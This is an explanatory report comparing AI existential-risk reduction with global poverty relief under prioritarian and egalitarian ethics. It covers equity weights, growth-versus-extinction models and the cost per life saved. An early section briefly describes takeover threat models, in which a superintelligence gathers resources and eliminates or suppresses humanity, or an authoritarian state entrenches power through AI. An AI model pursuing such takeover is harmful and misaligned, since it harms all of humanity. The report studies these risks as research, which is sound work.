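# Priority to the worst-off and equality in comparisons of AI risk with global poverty

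## The comparison, and what it means to give extra weight to the worst-off

In ethics and philanthropy, comparing artificial intelligence (AI) risk with global poverty means asking whether limited money and effort should go to lowering the chance that advanced AI causes a global catastrophe or to helping people who are very poor now. The usual argument for prioritising AI risk is that a catastrophe could affect so many people, including every later generation, that even a small cut in its probability can do more expected good than the best health programmes.

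That argument normally adds up benefits without regard to who receives them, but many people think the recipient matters. Some give extra weight to benefits for the worst-off, and others hold that inequality is bad in itself. On either view, people living on a few dollars a day seem to have a stronger claim than they would if we only added up benefits. Whether their claim is strong enough to change the ranking depends on the exact version of the view and on what an AI catastrophe would be like.

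### The two causes

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) describes two ways in which AI could go permanently wrong, both involving artificial superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain. In a takeover, such a system gathers resources and heads off threats to achieve its aims, and it eliminates humanity or permanently suppresses it. In an entrenchment, humans stay in charge at first. An authoritarian country builds superintelligence with a large enough lead over its rivals and uses AI police and an AI army to make rebellion impossible. Its leader then hands power to a successor system with the same ideology.

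Either would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. But extinction and survival under bad rule are very different for anyone concerned with the worst-off. Extinction kills everyone alive and leaves nobody afterwards to be badly off, whereas bad rule could leave enormous numbers of people, and perhaps AI systems whose lives matter morally, living badly for as long as civilisation lasts.

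Extreme poverty means living below the World Bank's international poverty line, currently $3.00 per person per day in 2021 purchasing-power-parity dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries. Using national accounts, the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) projects that 811 million people, one in ten, live below the line in 2026. For 2024, the latest year with enough survey data, the World Bank (2026) put the number at 824 million in its September update. The total was around 2.3 billion in 1990, according to the World Bank's *Poverty* overview, but the decline has nearly stopped, and at the growth rates of the past decade the number will be higher in 2030 than it is today.

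Most of these people live well below the line. According to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*, the average person in extreme poverty consumes $1.95 a day, compared with a world average of $22. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, links a budget under $3 a day to unmet basic needs such as food and shelter.

Poverty also kills people, especially young children. The WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026) cites a United Nations estimate that 4.9 million children died before the age of five in 2024, 2.3 million of them newborns. Proven, low-cost measures and decent health care could have prevented most of these deaths. Sub-Saharan Africa accounted for 58 percent of the deaths, and malaria was the largest single cause of death after the first month of life. *Child mortality fell to a record low. Then progress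 stalled* (Parrou and Kraus, 2026) reports that a child born in Chad is 39 times more likely to die before five than a child born in Norway.

### Ranking causes by expected good per dollar

Donors who compare causes usually want to know how much good an extra dollar does. When the result is uncertain, they calculate the expected value by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 5,000 lives then counts the same as saving five lives for certain.

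Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets, which protect people from malaria while they sleep, as the near-term side of the comparison. Based on figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell, nets save a life for around $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives on average. Greaves and MacAskill treat this as a rough upper bound on the near-term good that money can do, though they grant that something more speculative might do more.

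They assume a 0.1 percent chance, over the coming century, of an AI-driven catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, though they report that expert estimates tend to fall between 1 and 10 percent. They then suppose that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert the catastrophe in 1 percent of the cases where it would otherwise happen. That would lower the risk by 1 percent of 0.1 percent, or one in 100,000. A billion dollars is ten million times $100, so each $100 would lower the risk by one in a trillion.

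What that reduction is worth depends on how many lives the future would otherwise hold. Greaves and MacAskill use three estimates.

| Estimate | Expected future lives | Equivalent lives saved per $100 on AI risk | Multiple of bednets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 10²⁴ | 1 trillion | 40 trillion |
| Low | 10¹⁸ | 1 million | 40 million |
| Restricted | 10¹⁴ | 100 | 4,000 |

The restricted estimate assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and lasts about a million years, with ten billion lives per century. The low estimate corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance that humans settle the solar system. The main estimate gives some weight to much larger futures, including settlement of the galaxy and conscious digital minds.

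This works only if the effect lasts, and most effects of present action fade. Greaves and MacAskill respond with the idea of a persistent state, a condition the world tends to stay in for a very long time once it enters it. Extinction is the clearest case, and rule by an entrenched superintelligence could be another. An action that raises the odds of a good persistent state over a bad one keeps its value for as long as the state lasts.

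The inputs are illustrative. Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, and the 1 percent figure is their own judgment. They also describe the field as of 2021, when the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus area spent under $30 million a year on it. They call this neglect crucial to their argument, so the figure for an extra dollar would need re-estimating as spending grows.

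Another objection is to the method. *Summary*, Thornley's digest of the paper, explains why it can seem fanatical to spend $1 billion on a one-in-100,000 chance when the same money would almost certainly help many people. At $4,000 a life, $1 billion would save 250,000 people if the bednet programme could absorb that much money at a constant cost. Greaves and MacAskill count the charge of fanaticism among the most pressing objections to their view and reject it only tentatively.

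The baseline is also utilitarian, meaning that the value of an outcome is the total well-being in it. A life saved in Chad and a life added in the year 900,000 therefore count equally if they contain equal well-being. Greaves and MacAskill hold that their conclusion survives if we give priority to the worse off instead. To judge whether they are right, we need to state the rival views exactly.

### Four ways to rank outcomes

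The table shows four possible outcomes for a world of two people. The "Person" columns give each person's lifetime well-being, meaning how well their life goes as a whole.

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Total | Sum of logarithms | Lowest level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 18 | **20** | 3.58 | 2 | 16 |
| B | 4 | 12 | 16 | **3.87** | 4 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 13 | 3.69 | **5** | 3 |
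| D | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2.77 | 4 | **0** |

Utilitarianism is the view that the outcome with the larger sum of well-being is better. Utilitarians therefore choose A, and it makes no difference to them that Person 2 has nine times as much as Person 1.

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off the person who receives it. Prioritarians also sum across people, but they first transform each person's well-being with a function that rises more and more slowly. If that function is the logarithm, B ranks best. Person 2 loses six units in going from A to B and Person 1 gains only two, but Person 1 starts from a very low level, so the gain outweighs the loss.

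Maximin ranks options by how good the worst position is in each. Here the positions are persons, though the philosopher John Rawls applied related reasoning to social groups, and other writers apply it to generations or possible outcomes. Maximin selects C, where nobody falls below 5, and would still do so if Person 2 had a million units in B. It ranks B and D equally because the lowest level in each is 4. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst-off person in each option, which puts B ahead.

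Telic egalitarianism is the view that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. Judged by equality alone, D is best, although both people are worse off there than in C. Hardly anyone accepts that D is best overall, so egalitarians normally also hold that it is better if people are better off. They then have to decide how much weight to give each principle. For example, if one subtracts 0.7 of the gap from the total, C scores 10.9, B 10.4, A 8.8 and D 8. A smaller penalty for the gap would move A up, so egalitarianism does not give a ranking until those weights are specified.

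Prioritarianism has a free choice in it too. The standard form scores an outcome by adding up g(u) over everyone, where u is a person's well-being and

g(u) = u^(1−γ) / (1−γ).

At γ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the natural logarithm of u replaces it. The priority parameter γ sets how fast the moral weight of a benefit falls as the recipient's well-being rises. The weight of a small benefit is the slope of g, which is u^(−γ). This is 1 for a person at well-being 1, whatever the value of γ, and 10^(−γ) for a person at well-being 10, so a small benefit to the worse-off person counts 10^γ times as much.

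| γ | Weight at well-being 1 relative to well-being 10 | Best outcome among A to D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarianism) | 1 | A |
| 0.5 | about 3.2 | A |
| 1 | 10 | B |
| 2 | 100 | C |

A mild prioritarian thus agrees with the utilitarian about these four outcomes, and a strong one agrees with maximin. As γ grows without limit, the ranking approaches leximin. The ratios hold only for small benefits, because the weight on a person's gains shrinks as that person becomes better off. At γ = 1, raising one person from 1 to 2 counts about seven times as much as raising another from 10 to 11. The formula also works only for well-being above zero, so anyone who uses it has to decide what sort of life counts as zero.

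Even the weight of 100 at γ = 2 is much smaller than the factor of 4,000 by which AI risk leads bednets in the baseline, on the most cautious of the three estimates. This comparison is only a rough guide, because a saved life is a large benefit, and nobody knows how well off future people will be or whether such weights apply to people who might never exist.

### Equality and priority

In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), a lecture he gave in 1991, the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that people confuse two different ideas when they describe concern for the poor as concern for equality, as they often do. He started from Thomas Nagel's case of a parent who has one healthy child and one with a serious health condition. The parent must choose between a suburb, which is better for the healthy child, and a city, where the ill child can get treatment. Parfit gave the healthy and ill children levels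 of well-being of 25 and 9 in the suburb, and 20 and 10 in the city. The healthy child would gain five units from the suburb, and the ill child only one from the city. A utilitarian would pick the suburb because its total is 34, compared with 30 in the city. Nagel thought that a parent who moved to the city would be making an egalitarian decision.

Parfit pointed out that a parent can choose to move to the city without valuing equality. The parent may think that helping a child matters more when that child is doing badly. He compared this with altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if there were nobody below them. On the priority view, likewise, a benefit to a badly off person matters more because of that person's absolute level of well-being, regardless of how well off other people are.

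If we read Parfit's numbers as levels on the scale of the formula above, a prioritarian with γ = 1 still chooses the suburb, and chooses the city only once γ reaches about 1.9. The threshold is this high because the benefits differ by five to one, while one child is only a little over twice as well off as the other.

The simplest case in which utilitarians disagree with both egalitarians and prioritarians is a pure transfer. Suppose three units of well-being move from a person at 10 to a person at 2, leaving them at 7 and 5. The total is the same, so a utilitarian is indifferent, but prioritarians and egalitarians both consider the change an improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) cites a theorem that for any prioritarian ranking, there is some measure of inequality such that total well-being minus inequality gives the same ranking.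 An egalitarian and a prioritarian can therefore agree about every choice for different reasons.

If inequality is bad in itself, then D is better than B in one respect, even though it is worse for Person 2 and better for nobody. This is the levelling-down objection to egalitarianism, and prioritarians avoid it because they see nothing good in Person 2's loss.

On many measures of inequality, the comparison between two present-day policies can depend on people who lived long ago. If historians found that the ancient Egyptians had lived far better than anyone supposed, the discovery could alter the comparison, because it would change where people alive today stand in the whole distribution of lives. Prioritarians can ignore the discovery, because on their view the ranking of two outcomes never depends on people whom the choice doesn't affect. Philosophers call this property separability. It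 matters in practice when a comparison may involve trillions of future lives, because without it one may have to know how everyone else fares before deciding whom to help.

### A dollar to the poor and a benefit to the badly off

A utilitarian can accept that money does more good among the poor but reject the similar-sounding claim that the poor should have priority. In the unpublished manuscript *On giving priority to the worse off*, Parfit (1991) based the priority view on the diminishing moral importance of well-being, which he distinguished from the diminishing usefulness of resources.

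How much a person benefits from extra resources is a matter of fact. An extra dollar may buy food for a poor person but make no noticeable difference to a rich one. Economists use the income elasticity η to describe how fast the well-being gained from an extra dollar falls as income rises. At η = 1, the gain is inversely proportional to income, so an extra dollar yields about eleven times as much well-being for someone who consumes $1.95 a day as for someone at the world average of $22. This alone gives utilitarians a strong reason to send money to the poor.

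Moral priority further increases the value of giving the dollar to the poorer person. Suppose, for illustration, that the poorer person's well-being is 2 and the average person's is 4. With γ = 1, each unit of well-being counts twice as much for the poorer person, so the dollar does about 23 times as much good there instead of about 11 times. Analysts who use such multipliers as equity weights in cost-benefit estimates should state whether the weights reflect the larger benefit of a dollar to a poorer person, the extra moral weight given to that benefit, or both. The difference is easiest to see when no money is involved. If a single dose of a painkiller would relieve the same amount of suffering in either of two patients, a utilitarian would be indifferent between them, while a prioritarian would give it to the patient whose life has gone worse.

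Greaves and MacAskill's baseline, 0.025 lives saved per $100 spent on bed nets, already reflects much of the fact that money goes further among the poor. Nets save lives cheaply partly because many of the people at risk are too poor to have bought protection themselves. Pointing out that $100 does more in a malarial village than in a rich city is therefore no objection to their argument. A prioritarian objection has to hold that those 0.025 lives should get extra weight because the people saved are badly off.

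John Broome has questioned whether moral priority is distinct from utilitarianism. If we define a new measure of well-being equal to g(u), the prioritarian sum becomes a utilitarian sum of the new numbers. Prioritarians answer, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that a measure of well-being must be plausible independently of the moral ranking it supports. That seems right, but prioritarians then need an independent way to tell how much better one life is than another. Without one, nobody can say whether a given weight reflects the size of the benefit or the priority given to the person.

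### Priority when the outcome is uncertain

A donor who buys nets does not know which children the nets will save, and a donor who funds AI safety does not know whether there would have been a catastrophe otherwise. Prioritarians therefore have to decide whether to apply the weighting to people's prospects or to how their lives turn out. Ex ante prioritarians calculate each person's expected well-being, apply g to it, and add up the results. Ex post prioritarians apply g to each person's well-being in each possible outcome, add up the results within each outcome, and then average these totals across outcomes, weighted by probability.

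In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a coin toss will leave either Carlie or Dave with a well-being of 80 and the other with 20, and the alternative is 50 for both. Each person's expected well-being is 50 either way, so an ex ante prioritarian is indifferent. An ex post prioritarian prefers 50 for both, because the toss is certain to leave one of them at 20.

Each position has a problem. The ex ante prioritarian is indifferent between the two options while admitting that, however the coin lands, the result will be worse than 50 each. The ex post prioritarian, at γ = 1, would prefer giving Carlie and Dave 41 each for certain to the toss, although the toss gives both a higher expected well-being. No prioritarian rule avoids both problems if a prospect's value to a person equals that person's expected well-being.

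Early death is a large part of the difference between the poor and the rich. Because well-being here is measured over a whole life, a child who dies of malaria at two is among the worst-off people. *Fair innings?*, an analysis of the value of reducing people's risk of death, proves that if a younger and an older person face the same risks and have the same income at every age, ex ante prioritarians always give the younger person more weight relative to the older one than utilitarians do.

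## Equity weights in cost-effectiveness estimates

Cost-effectiveness models usually reflect concern for the poor through a utility function, a formula that converts a person's consumption into well-being. The function's shape determines how much more a dollar counts for a poor person than for a rich one. It also determines how much a rich society gains from further growth, so it has a large role in economic models of AI risk.

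### The weight on a dollar

The usual formula has the same form as the prioritarian function g, with a person's consumption c in place of well-being and η in place of γ:

u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η).

As before, the natural logarithm replaces it at η = 1. The value of a small extra sum is the slope of the curve, c^(−η). Dividing one person's slope by another's gives the equity weight:

weight on the poorer person's dollar = (richer person's consumption / poorer person's consumption)^η.

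Someone on $100 a day has 50 times the income of someone on $2 a day, so a dollar counts 50 times as much for the poorer person at η = 1, about 354 times as much at η = 1.5 and 2,500 times as much at η = 2. Like the priority weights, these ratios hold only for small amounts. At η = 1, an extra $2 a day for each person would be worth only about 35 times as much to the poorer one.

To add moral priority, we need to know how well off each person is, which means choosing the consumption level at which a life has zero well-being. Suppose that level is $1 a day, that η = 1, and that both people live equally long at their present level of consumption. Well-being is then ln 2, or 0.69, for the poorer person and ln 100, or 4.6, for the richer one. The richer person is 6.64 times as well off, so with γ = 1 each unit of well-being counts 6.64 times as much for the poorer person. The dollar's total weight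 becomes 50 × 6.64, or about 332. If we put the zero point at 50 cents a day instead, the total falls to about 191.

The figure of 332 is close to the 354 given by η = 1.5 with no moral priority, so the choice between the two pairs of numbers hardly matters for cash. It matters a lot for the painkiller in the earlier example, because the poorer patient gets a weight of 6.6 under the first pair and 1 under the second.

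Using one number for both the usefulness of money and priority to the worst-off therefore leads to errors. Suppose an analyst surveys people about how much more a dollar should count for the poor, and their answers imply a weight of 354. Those answers probably reflect a sense of fairness as well as the usefulness of money, so multiplying by 6.6 for priority would count fairness twice and raise the weight to about 2,350.

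A worse error is to apply a dollar weight to lives. On the most cautious of Greaves and MacAskill's three estimates, reducing AI risk is 4,000 times as cost-effective as bednets. If future people live like the person on $100 a day, a priority weight of 6.6 on the lives that nets save cuts that ratio to roughly 600. Applying a dollar weight of 354 to those lives instead would cut it to 11, and a weight of 2,500 would cut it to 1.6. Most of that drop would come from treating a child's survival like a cash payment.

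Using a fixed γ means assuming that doubling everyone's well-being leaves the trade-off between the better and worse off unchanged. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, study rules without this property. They start from hospital triage, where doctors normally favour the sickest patients but in a disaster try to save as many lives as possible. As society's overall welfare falls, one family of their rules becomes more utilitarian and another gives the worst-off more priority. Someone who accepts the triage pattern would give the worst-off less extra weight in a catastrophe than in normal times.

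### What governments and charities do

British officials use HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) to assess spending proposals. To weight a benefit, they divide the median income of the national population by the median income of the group that receives it, after adjusting for household size, and raise the result to the power 1.3. A group on half the national median gets a weight of about 2.5. HM Treasury describes 1.3 as an estimate of how fast the marginal utility of income falls, so it is a value of η and includes no moral priority. Officials must show the unweighted figures alongside the weighted ones. They count only costs and benefits to UK society, so the formula is never applied to gaps as wide as the one between $2 and $100 a day.

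Even within one government, η varies with the task. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), which covers costs and benefits in different years, sets η at 1.0, although it cites estimates as high as 1.5. Under this guidance, officials discount future money partly because people will be richer, but they drop that part of the discount for health and survival, because an extra year of life does not become less valuable as incomes rise. Part of the disagreement over η is about what it should measure. The *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review, notes that citizens' own preferences and a government's judgment of what is best for society can lead to different values.

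In November 2023, the US Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its guide to regulatory analysis, to allow federal agencies to weight benefits by income, with a suggested elasticity of 1.4. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the office to revoke the revision and bring back the 2003 version. That version calls for a description of who gains and loses but includes no income weights.

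GiveWell, the charity evaluator behind the bednet figure, has long measured income gains in logarithms, which means η = 1. Doubling a person's consumption for a year then has the same value at any income, but it costs 50 times as much for someone on $100 a day as for someone on $2. Coefficient Giving, the large American funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, also adopted logarithms in its 2021 framework for health and development grants. The framework counted a dollar to someone earning $50,000 a year as one unit, so a dollar to someone on $500 a year counted as 100 units.

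| Body and use | η | Weight on a dollar at $2 a day relative to $100 a day |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell and Coefficient Giving, income gains | 1.0 | 50 |
| HM Treasury, discounting | 1.0 | 50 |
| HM Treasury, distributional weights | 1.3 | 162 |
| Circular A-4 (2023, withdrawn) | 1.4 | 239 |

These are all weights for the usefulness of money. They make cash for the poor look far better than cash for the rich, but they do little to help rank bednets against AI safety, where the main benefit on both sides is survival. How much a dollar is worth to the donor doesn't affect the ranking either, because the donor gives up the same dollar in both cases.

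### Growth against the risk of extinction

Economists who model AI risk also use this utility function to ask how much danger faster growth could justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how long to run it. Everyone has the same consumption, and death counts as zero utility. Jones's γ, the curvature of utility, is the η used here. He adds a constant to the utility function so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption, in line with common American estimates.

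Running the AI for another year raises consumption by 10 percent and puts everything at a 1 percent risk. Society should therefore stop once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, ten being the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. How rich people must become before the value of life climbs from six to ten depends on η:

- At η = 1, the value of life rises only with the logarithm of consumption. Consumption has to grow about 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of one in three.
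- At η = 2, the value of life rises much faster. Society stops after 4.5 years, when it is 57 percent richer and has run a total risk of 4 percent.
- At η = 3, it stops after 2.4 years and a total risk of 2 percent.

If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the stopping point is five, below the starting value of six, so society should never switch the AI on for any of these values of η.

Higher curvature makes growth a weaker reason to accept risk. When η is above 1, well-being has a ceiling, however much people consume. People already near that ceiling have little to gain from growth, but they would lose everything in an extinction.

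Jones also calculates the largest one-off risk worth taking for permanently faster growth. Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask a similar question in *The Economics of p(doom)*. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. In their model, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year if AI does not take over. If it does, a well-aligned AI can raise growth to 30 percent, but a misaligned one kills everyone immediately. The table gives their results for a 3 percent discount rate. Their preferred curvature, θ, is 1.5.

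| η | Jones: 10% growth | Jones: infinite consumption | Jones: 10% growth and half the death rate | Growiec and Prettner: 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Jones uses 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 45% |
| 1.5 | – | – | – | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | – |

Jones's results for a halved death rate are much higher because longer lives, unlike extra consumption, do not run into the ceiling.

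At η = 2 the two models have the same curvature, but their results differ by a factor of more than 4,000. Much of the gap comes from the zero point, the level of consumption at which life has no value. Jones's calibration puts the average American at six-sevenths of the maximum possible well-being. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times the zero point, which at η = 2 puts people within 0.002 percent of the maximum before AI arrives. Their extreme caution at high curvature therefore depends heavily on an assumption about how good life already is, which is hard to accept when applied to someone in extreme poverty.

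### One representative person or many

Both sets of calculations represent everyone by a single person, so they don't distinguish rich from poor. Growiec and Prettner also give a more general formula with a parameter for aversion to inequality, but they don't use it to calculate their results. At the parameter's extreme, the formula depends only on the consumption of the person who consumes least.

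Adding moral priority to a one-person model does not fix this. When everyone is identical, ex ante prioritarianism leaves every ranking unchanged, while ex post prioritarianism makes society more cautious. If we apply g to future well-being, with γ between 0 and 1, the value of life in Jones's stopping rule rises by a factor of 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.5, it starts at twelve instead of six, already above the threshold of ten. A society that would have run the AI for 40 years at η = 1 should now never start it, even though γ is meant to express concern for the poor and the model has no poor people.

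Suppose one person in the model has the American average that Jones uses, $40,000 a year or about $110 a day, and another has a fiftieth of that, about $2.20 a day. At η = 1, the richer person values a year of life at six times their annual consumption, and the poorer person at about 2.1 times theirs. With a yearly extinction risk of 2 percent, the richer person would refuse the AI. The poorer person would want to run it for 29 years, until consumption had risen 18-fold, and would accept a 44 percent chance of extinction over that time. Jones also concludes that people in the poorest countries would be more willing to gamble on much higher living standards. A planner who added up everyone's well-being would start the AI only if more than about a quarter of the population had about $2.20 a day.

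This assumes that AI raises everyone's consumption at the same rate. If the growth never reaches the poor, they face the same chance of dying but gain nothing, so they should reject even a tiny risk.

At higher curvature, the split produces absurd results. With η = 2 and Jones's American calibration, anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $16 a day, has negative well-being, so extinction would count as a benefit to them. At η = 3 the threshold is about $30 a day, above the world average of $22. Jones mentions a reason to doubt that a year of life can be worth less than a year's consumption. His formula works for the average American, but an analyst who wants to include the poor at high curvature would need a different zero point.

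### Paying to reduce the risk

In the later paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the development of AI as given and asks how much society should spend on making it safer. His representative person is an average American who faces a 1 percent chance of extinction over the next decade. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He gives no weight to future generations and fixes η at 2.

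On these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Halving the risk lowers this amount to 8.3 percent, while counting one future generation the size of the present one raises it to 29.5 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varied inputs. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP across the simulations but was zero in a third of them, typically because the risk was small and hard to reduce.

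Growiec and Prettner get even larger numbers. At η = 1, with 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, their planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. That may be conceivable for an average person in a booming economy, but someone in extreme poverty who lives on $1.95 a day would have 24 cents a day left.

A donor can't use either calculation to choose between AI safety and poverty relief, because both compare safety spending with ordinary consumption by the representative person. Jones's approximation implies that, counting only American lives, the first dollar spent on safety does about as much good as three dollars of average American consumption. At η = 1, a dollar to someone on $2 a day does as much good as $50 to someone on $100 a day, so on that count cash transfers do far more good than safety spending.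 But extinction would kill everyone, and the world has about 24 times as many people as the United States. If all their lives count equally, the first dollar spent on safety does as much good as about $70 of average American consumption. Safety spending is then slightly better than cash transfers at η = 1 and far worse at η = 2, before we count any future generations. It would compare less favorably with bednets than with cash. Both inputs to the safety estimate, the size of the risk and the effect of spending on it, are guesses.

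### Comparing the two causes directly

Coefficient Giving has avoided comparing all causes on one scale. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), its co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained that when several plausible moral outlooks lead to very different priorities, a large funder can set aside money for each. The funder has therefore budgeted for global catastrophic risks, including AI, separately from global health and development. Changing η alters which health and income projects look best within the development budget, but it does not move money between the budgets. A prioritarian who wanted more for the poor would have to argue for a different split.

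The research organisation Rethink Priorities released a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model in 2023 that expresses the results of health, animal welfare and catastrophic-risk projects in disability-adjusted life years, each equal to one lost year of healthy life. Users can change the inputs and choose between attitudes to risk, including one that puts extra weight on the worst possible outcomes. This differs from putting extra weight on the worst-off people. The risk setting can favour work against extinction, while prioritarian weights would favour a child at risk of malaria in every outcome, including the good ones. The 2023 model has no setting for how well off the recipients are, so a prioritarian would have to apply weights to the health results by hand and decide how well off the future people on the other side of the comparison are likely to be.

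## Deaths among the global poor in an AI catastrophe

Human extinction would kill every poor person alive, so work on AI risk might count as aid to the poor, even for a donor who cares only about them. We can test this by counting only people now alive and leaving out the future generations that dominate the longtermist argument.

### The cost per life saved

On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at a cost of $12,500 each. This is about three times the $4,000 they estimate it costs to save a life with bednets. About one in ten of the people saved, or 8,000, would be extremely poor, so the cost per extremely poor person saved is $125,000. If everyone saved by bednets is extremely poor, then for a donor who cares only about that group, bednets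 save about 31 times as many people per dollar as AI safety.

Nets now look somewhat more expensive. According to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, the grants it directed to nets between 2022 and 2024 saved a life for about $5,500 on average. The figure was $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $3,500 for vitamin A supplements and $4,500 for cash incentives that encourage childhood vaccination. Saving an additional life may cost more than these averages, because GiveWell estimates that its 2025 grants averaged 16 times its benchmark for cost-effectiveness, but it generally considered anything above 8 times.

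These changes are small compared with the uncertainty about AI safety, as the table shows.

| Cut in extinction risk per $1 billion | Expected lives saved | Cost per life | Cost per extremely poor life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | $125,000 | $1.25 million |
| 1 in 100,000 (baseline) | 80,000 | $12,500 | $125,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | $1,250 | $12,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | $125 | $1,250 |

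In the last two rows, $1 billion removes 1 percent of the risk, as Greaves and MacAskill suppose, but the risk is 1 percent or 10 percent instead of their 0.1 percent. AI safety matches nets at $5,500 per life if $1 billion lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 44,000, or by 1 in 4,400 if only the lives of extremely poor people count. If the risk is 10 percent, the top of the expert range, AI safety would therefore be the cheaper way to save extremely poor people even if only their lives counted. But this relies on a guess about how much of the risk money can remove.

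Other published guesses are less favourable. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* proposes that the United States spend up to $400 billion over a decade on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. Shulman and Thornley expect this to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, and think 0.5 points a better estimate. The cost per life is therefore $80,000 at 0.1 points and $16,000 at 0.5, both well above the cost of saving a life with nets. However, AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the package, so we can infer little from these averages about AI safety alone.

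On Jones's assumptions, spending a year of US GDP, roughly $29 trillion or $85,000 a person, would cut the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. That would save 20 million people worldwide in expectation, at about $1.4 million each.

This is hard to reconcile with his recommendation to spend 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years. That would cost each American about $134,000 and reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at his value of $10 million a life. His model appears to measure spending in decades of GDP but the value of life in years of consumption. If so, the first dollar spent on safety does as much good worldwide as about $7 of average American consumption, not the $70 his formula implies. Cash transfers to the very poor would then do more good than safety spending even at η = 1.

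If only people alive now count, the timing of a catastrophe also matters. Greaves and MacAskill's risk is spread over a century, and many people alive today will have died of other causes before a catastrophe late in that period. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80 percent of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to Americans alive in 2025. That share is smaller for later catastrophes, so the table overstates the value of AI safety if the danger is decades away.

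### How far priority can change the ranking

Giving extra weight to the very poor favours aid over reducing AI risk, but only up to a limit, because preventing extinction also helps the very poor. The calculation of this limit is original to this report.

Suppose AI work saves A lives per dollar and a share s of the people saved are very poor. Aid saves B lives per dollar, all of them very poor. Give each very poor life a weight of w and every other life a weight of 1. Then

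value of AI work relative to aid = (A/B) × [s + (1 − s)/w].

With no priority, w is 1 and the bracket equals 1. As w grows, the bracket shrinks towards s, so priority can reduce the value of AI work relative to aid by at most a factor of 1/s. If a tenth of those saved are very poor, that limit is 10. A weight of 2 then reduces the relative value by a factor of 1.8, a weight of 10 by 5.3 and a weight of 100 by 9.2.

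With nets at $5,500 a life, this has different consequences in different rows of the table:

- If $1 billion cuts the risk by one in 100,000, nets are already 2.3 times as cost-effective, and priority can widen their lead to at most 23.
- At one in 10,000, AI safety starts 4.4 times ahead, and a weight of about 7 on very poor lives cancels the lead.
- At one in 1,000, AI safety starts 44 times ahead, and no weight, however large, can put nets in front.

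The calculation assumes that everyone faces the same chance of dying in the catastrophe, that each life saved is an equal benefit before weighting, and that people not yet born don't count. It also assumes that all the aid reaches the very poor. Bed-net programmes cover whole districts, so some of the aid goes to people who are better off, and the true limit is therefore lower.

The weakest assumption is that all very poor people get the same weight. Bed nets mainly save young children. If very poor children under five were much worse off than very poor adults, they would get the highest weight, and s would be their share of the people saved. If that share were 2 percent, the limit would be 50 instead of 10. We therefore need to know how a prioritarian values a death, and whether dying young makes someone one of the worst-off.

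### The death of a poor child and of a rich one

A poor person who dies tends to lose fewer years of life than a rich person of the same age, and a utilitarian would also say that each of those years contains less well-being. A prioritarian agrees about the size of the loss but gives each unit of it more weight.

Suppose two children aged two will die without help. If saved, one would live to 60 on $2 a day and the other to 80 on $100 a day. As in the earlier example, let η be 1 and let life at $1 a day have zero well-being. A year of life is then worth 0.69 to the poorer child and 4.6 to the richer one. An ex post prioritarian measures the value of saving a child as g(lifetime well-being if saved) minus g(lifetime well-being if the child dies now).

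| γ | Value of saving the poorer child relative to the richer one |
|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarianism) | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 6.6 |

At γ = 1, only proportional gains matter, so income does not affect the comparison. Rescue makes one life 30 times as long and the other 40 times as long. *Fair innings?* reports the same pattern in a simulation of the American population. The value of reducing someone's risk of death rises with income for utilitarians, barely changes with income at γ = 1, and falls with income at γ = 2. Income gaps among Americans are much narrower than the gap between $2 and $100 a day, so the simulation does not show how the method works at the extremes.

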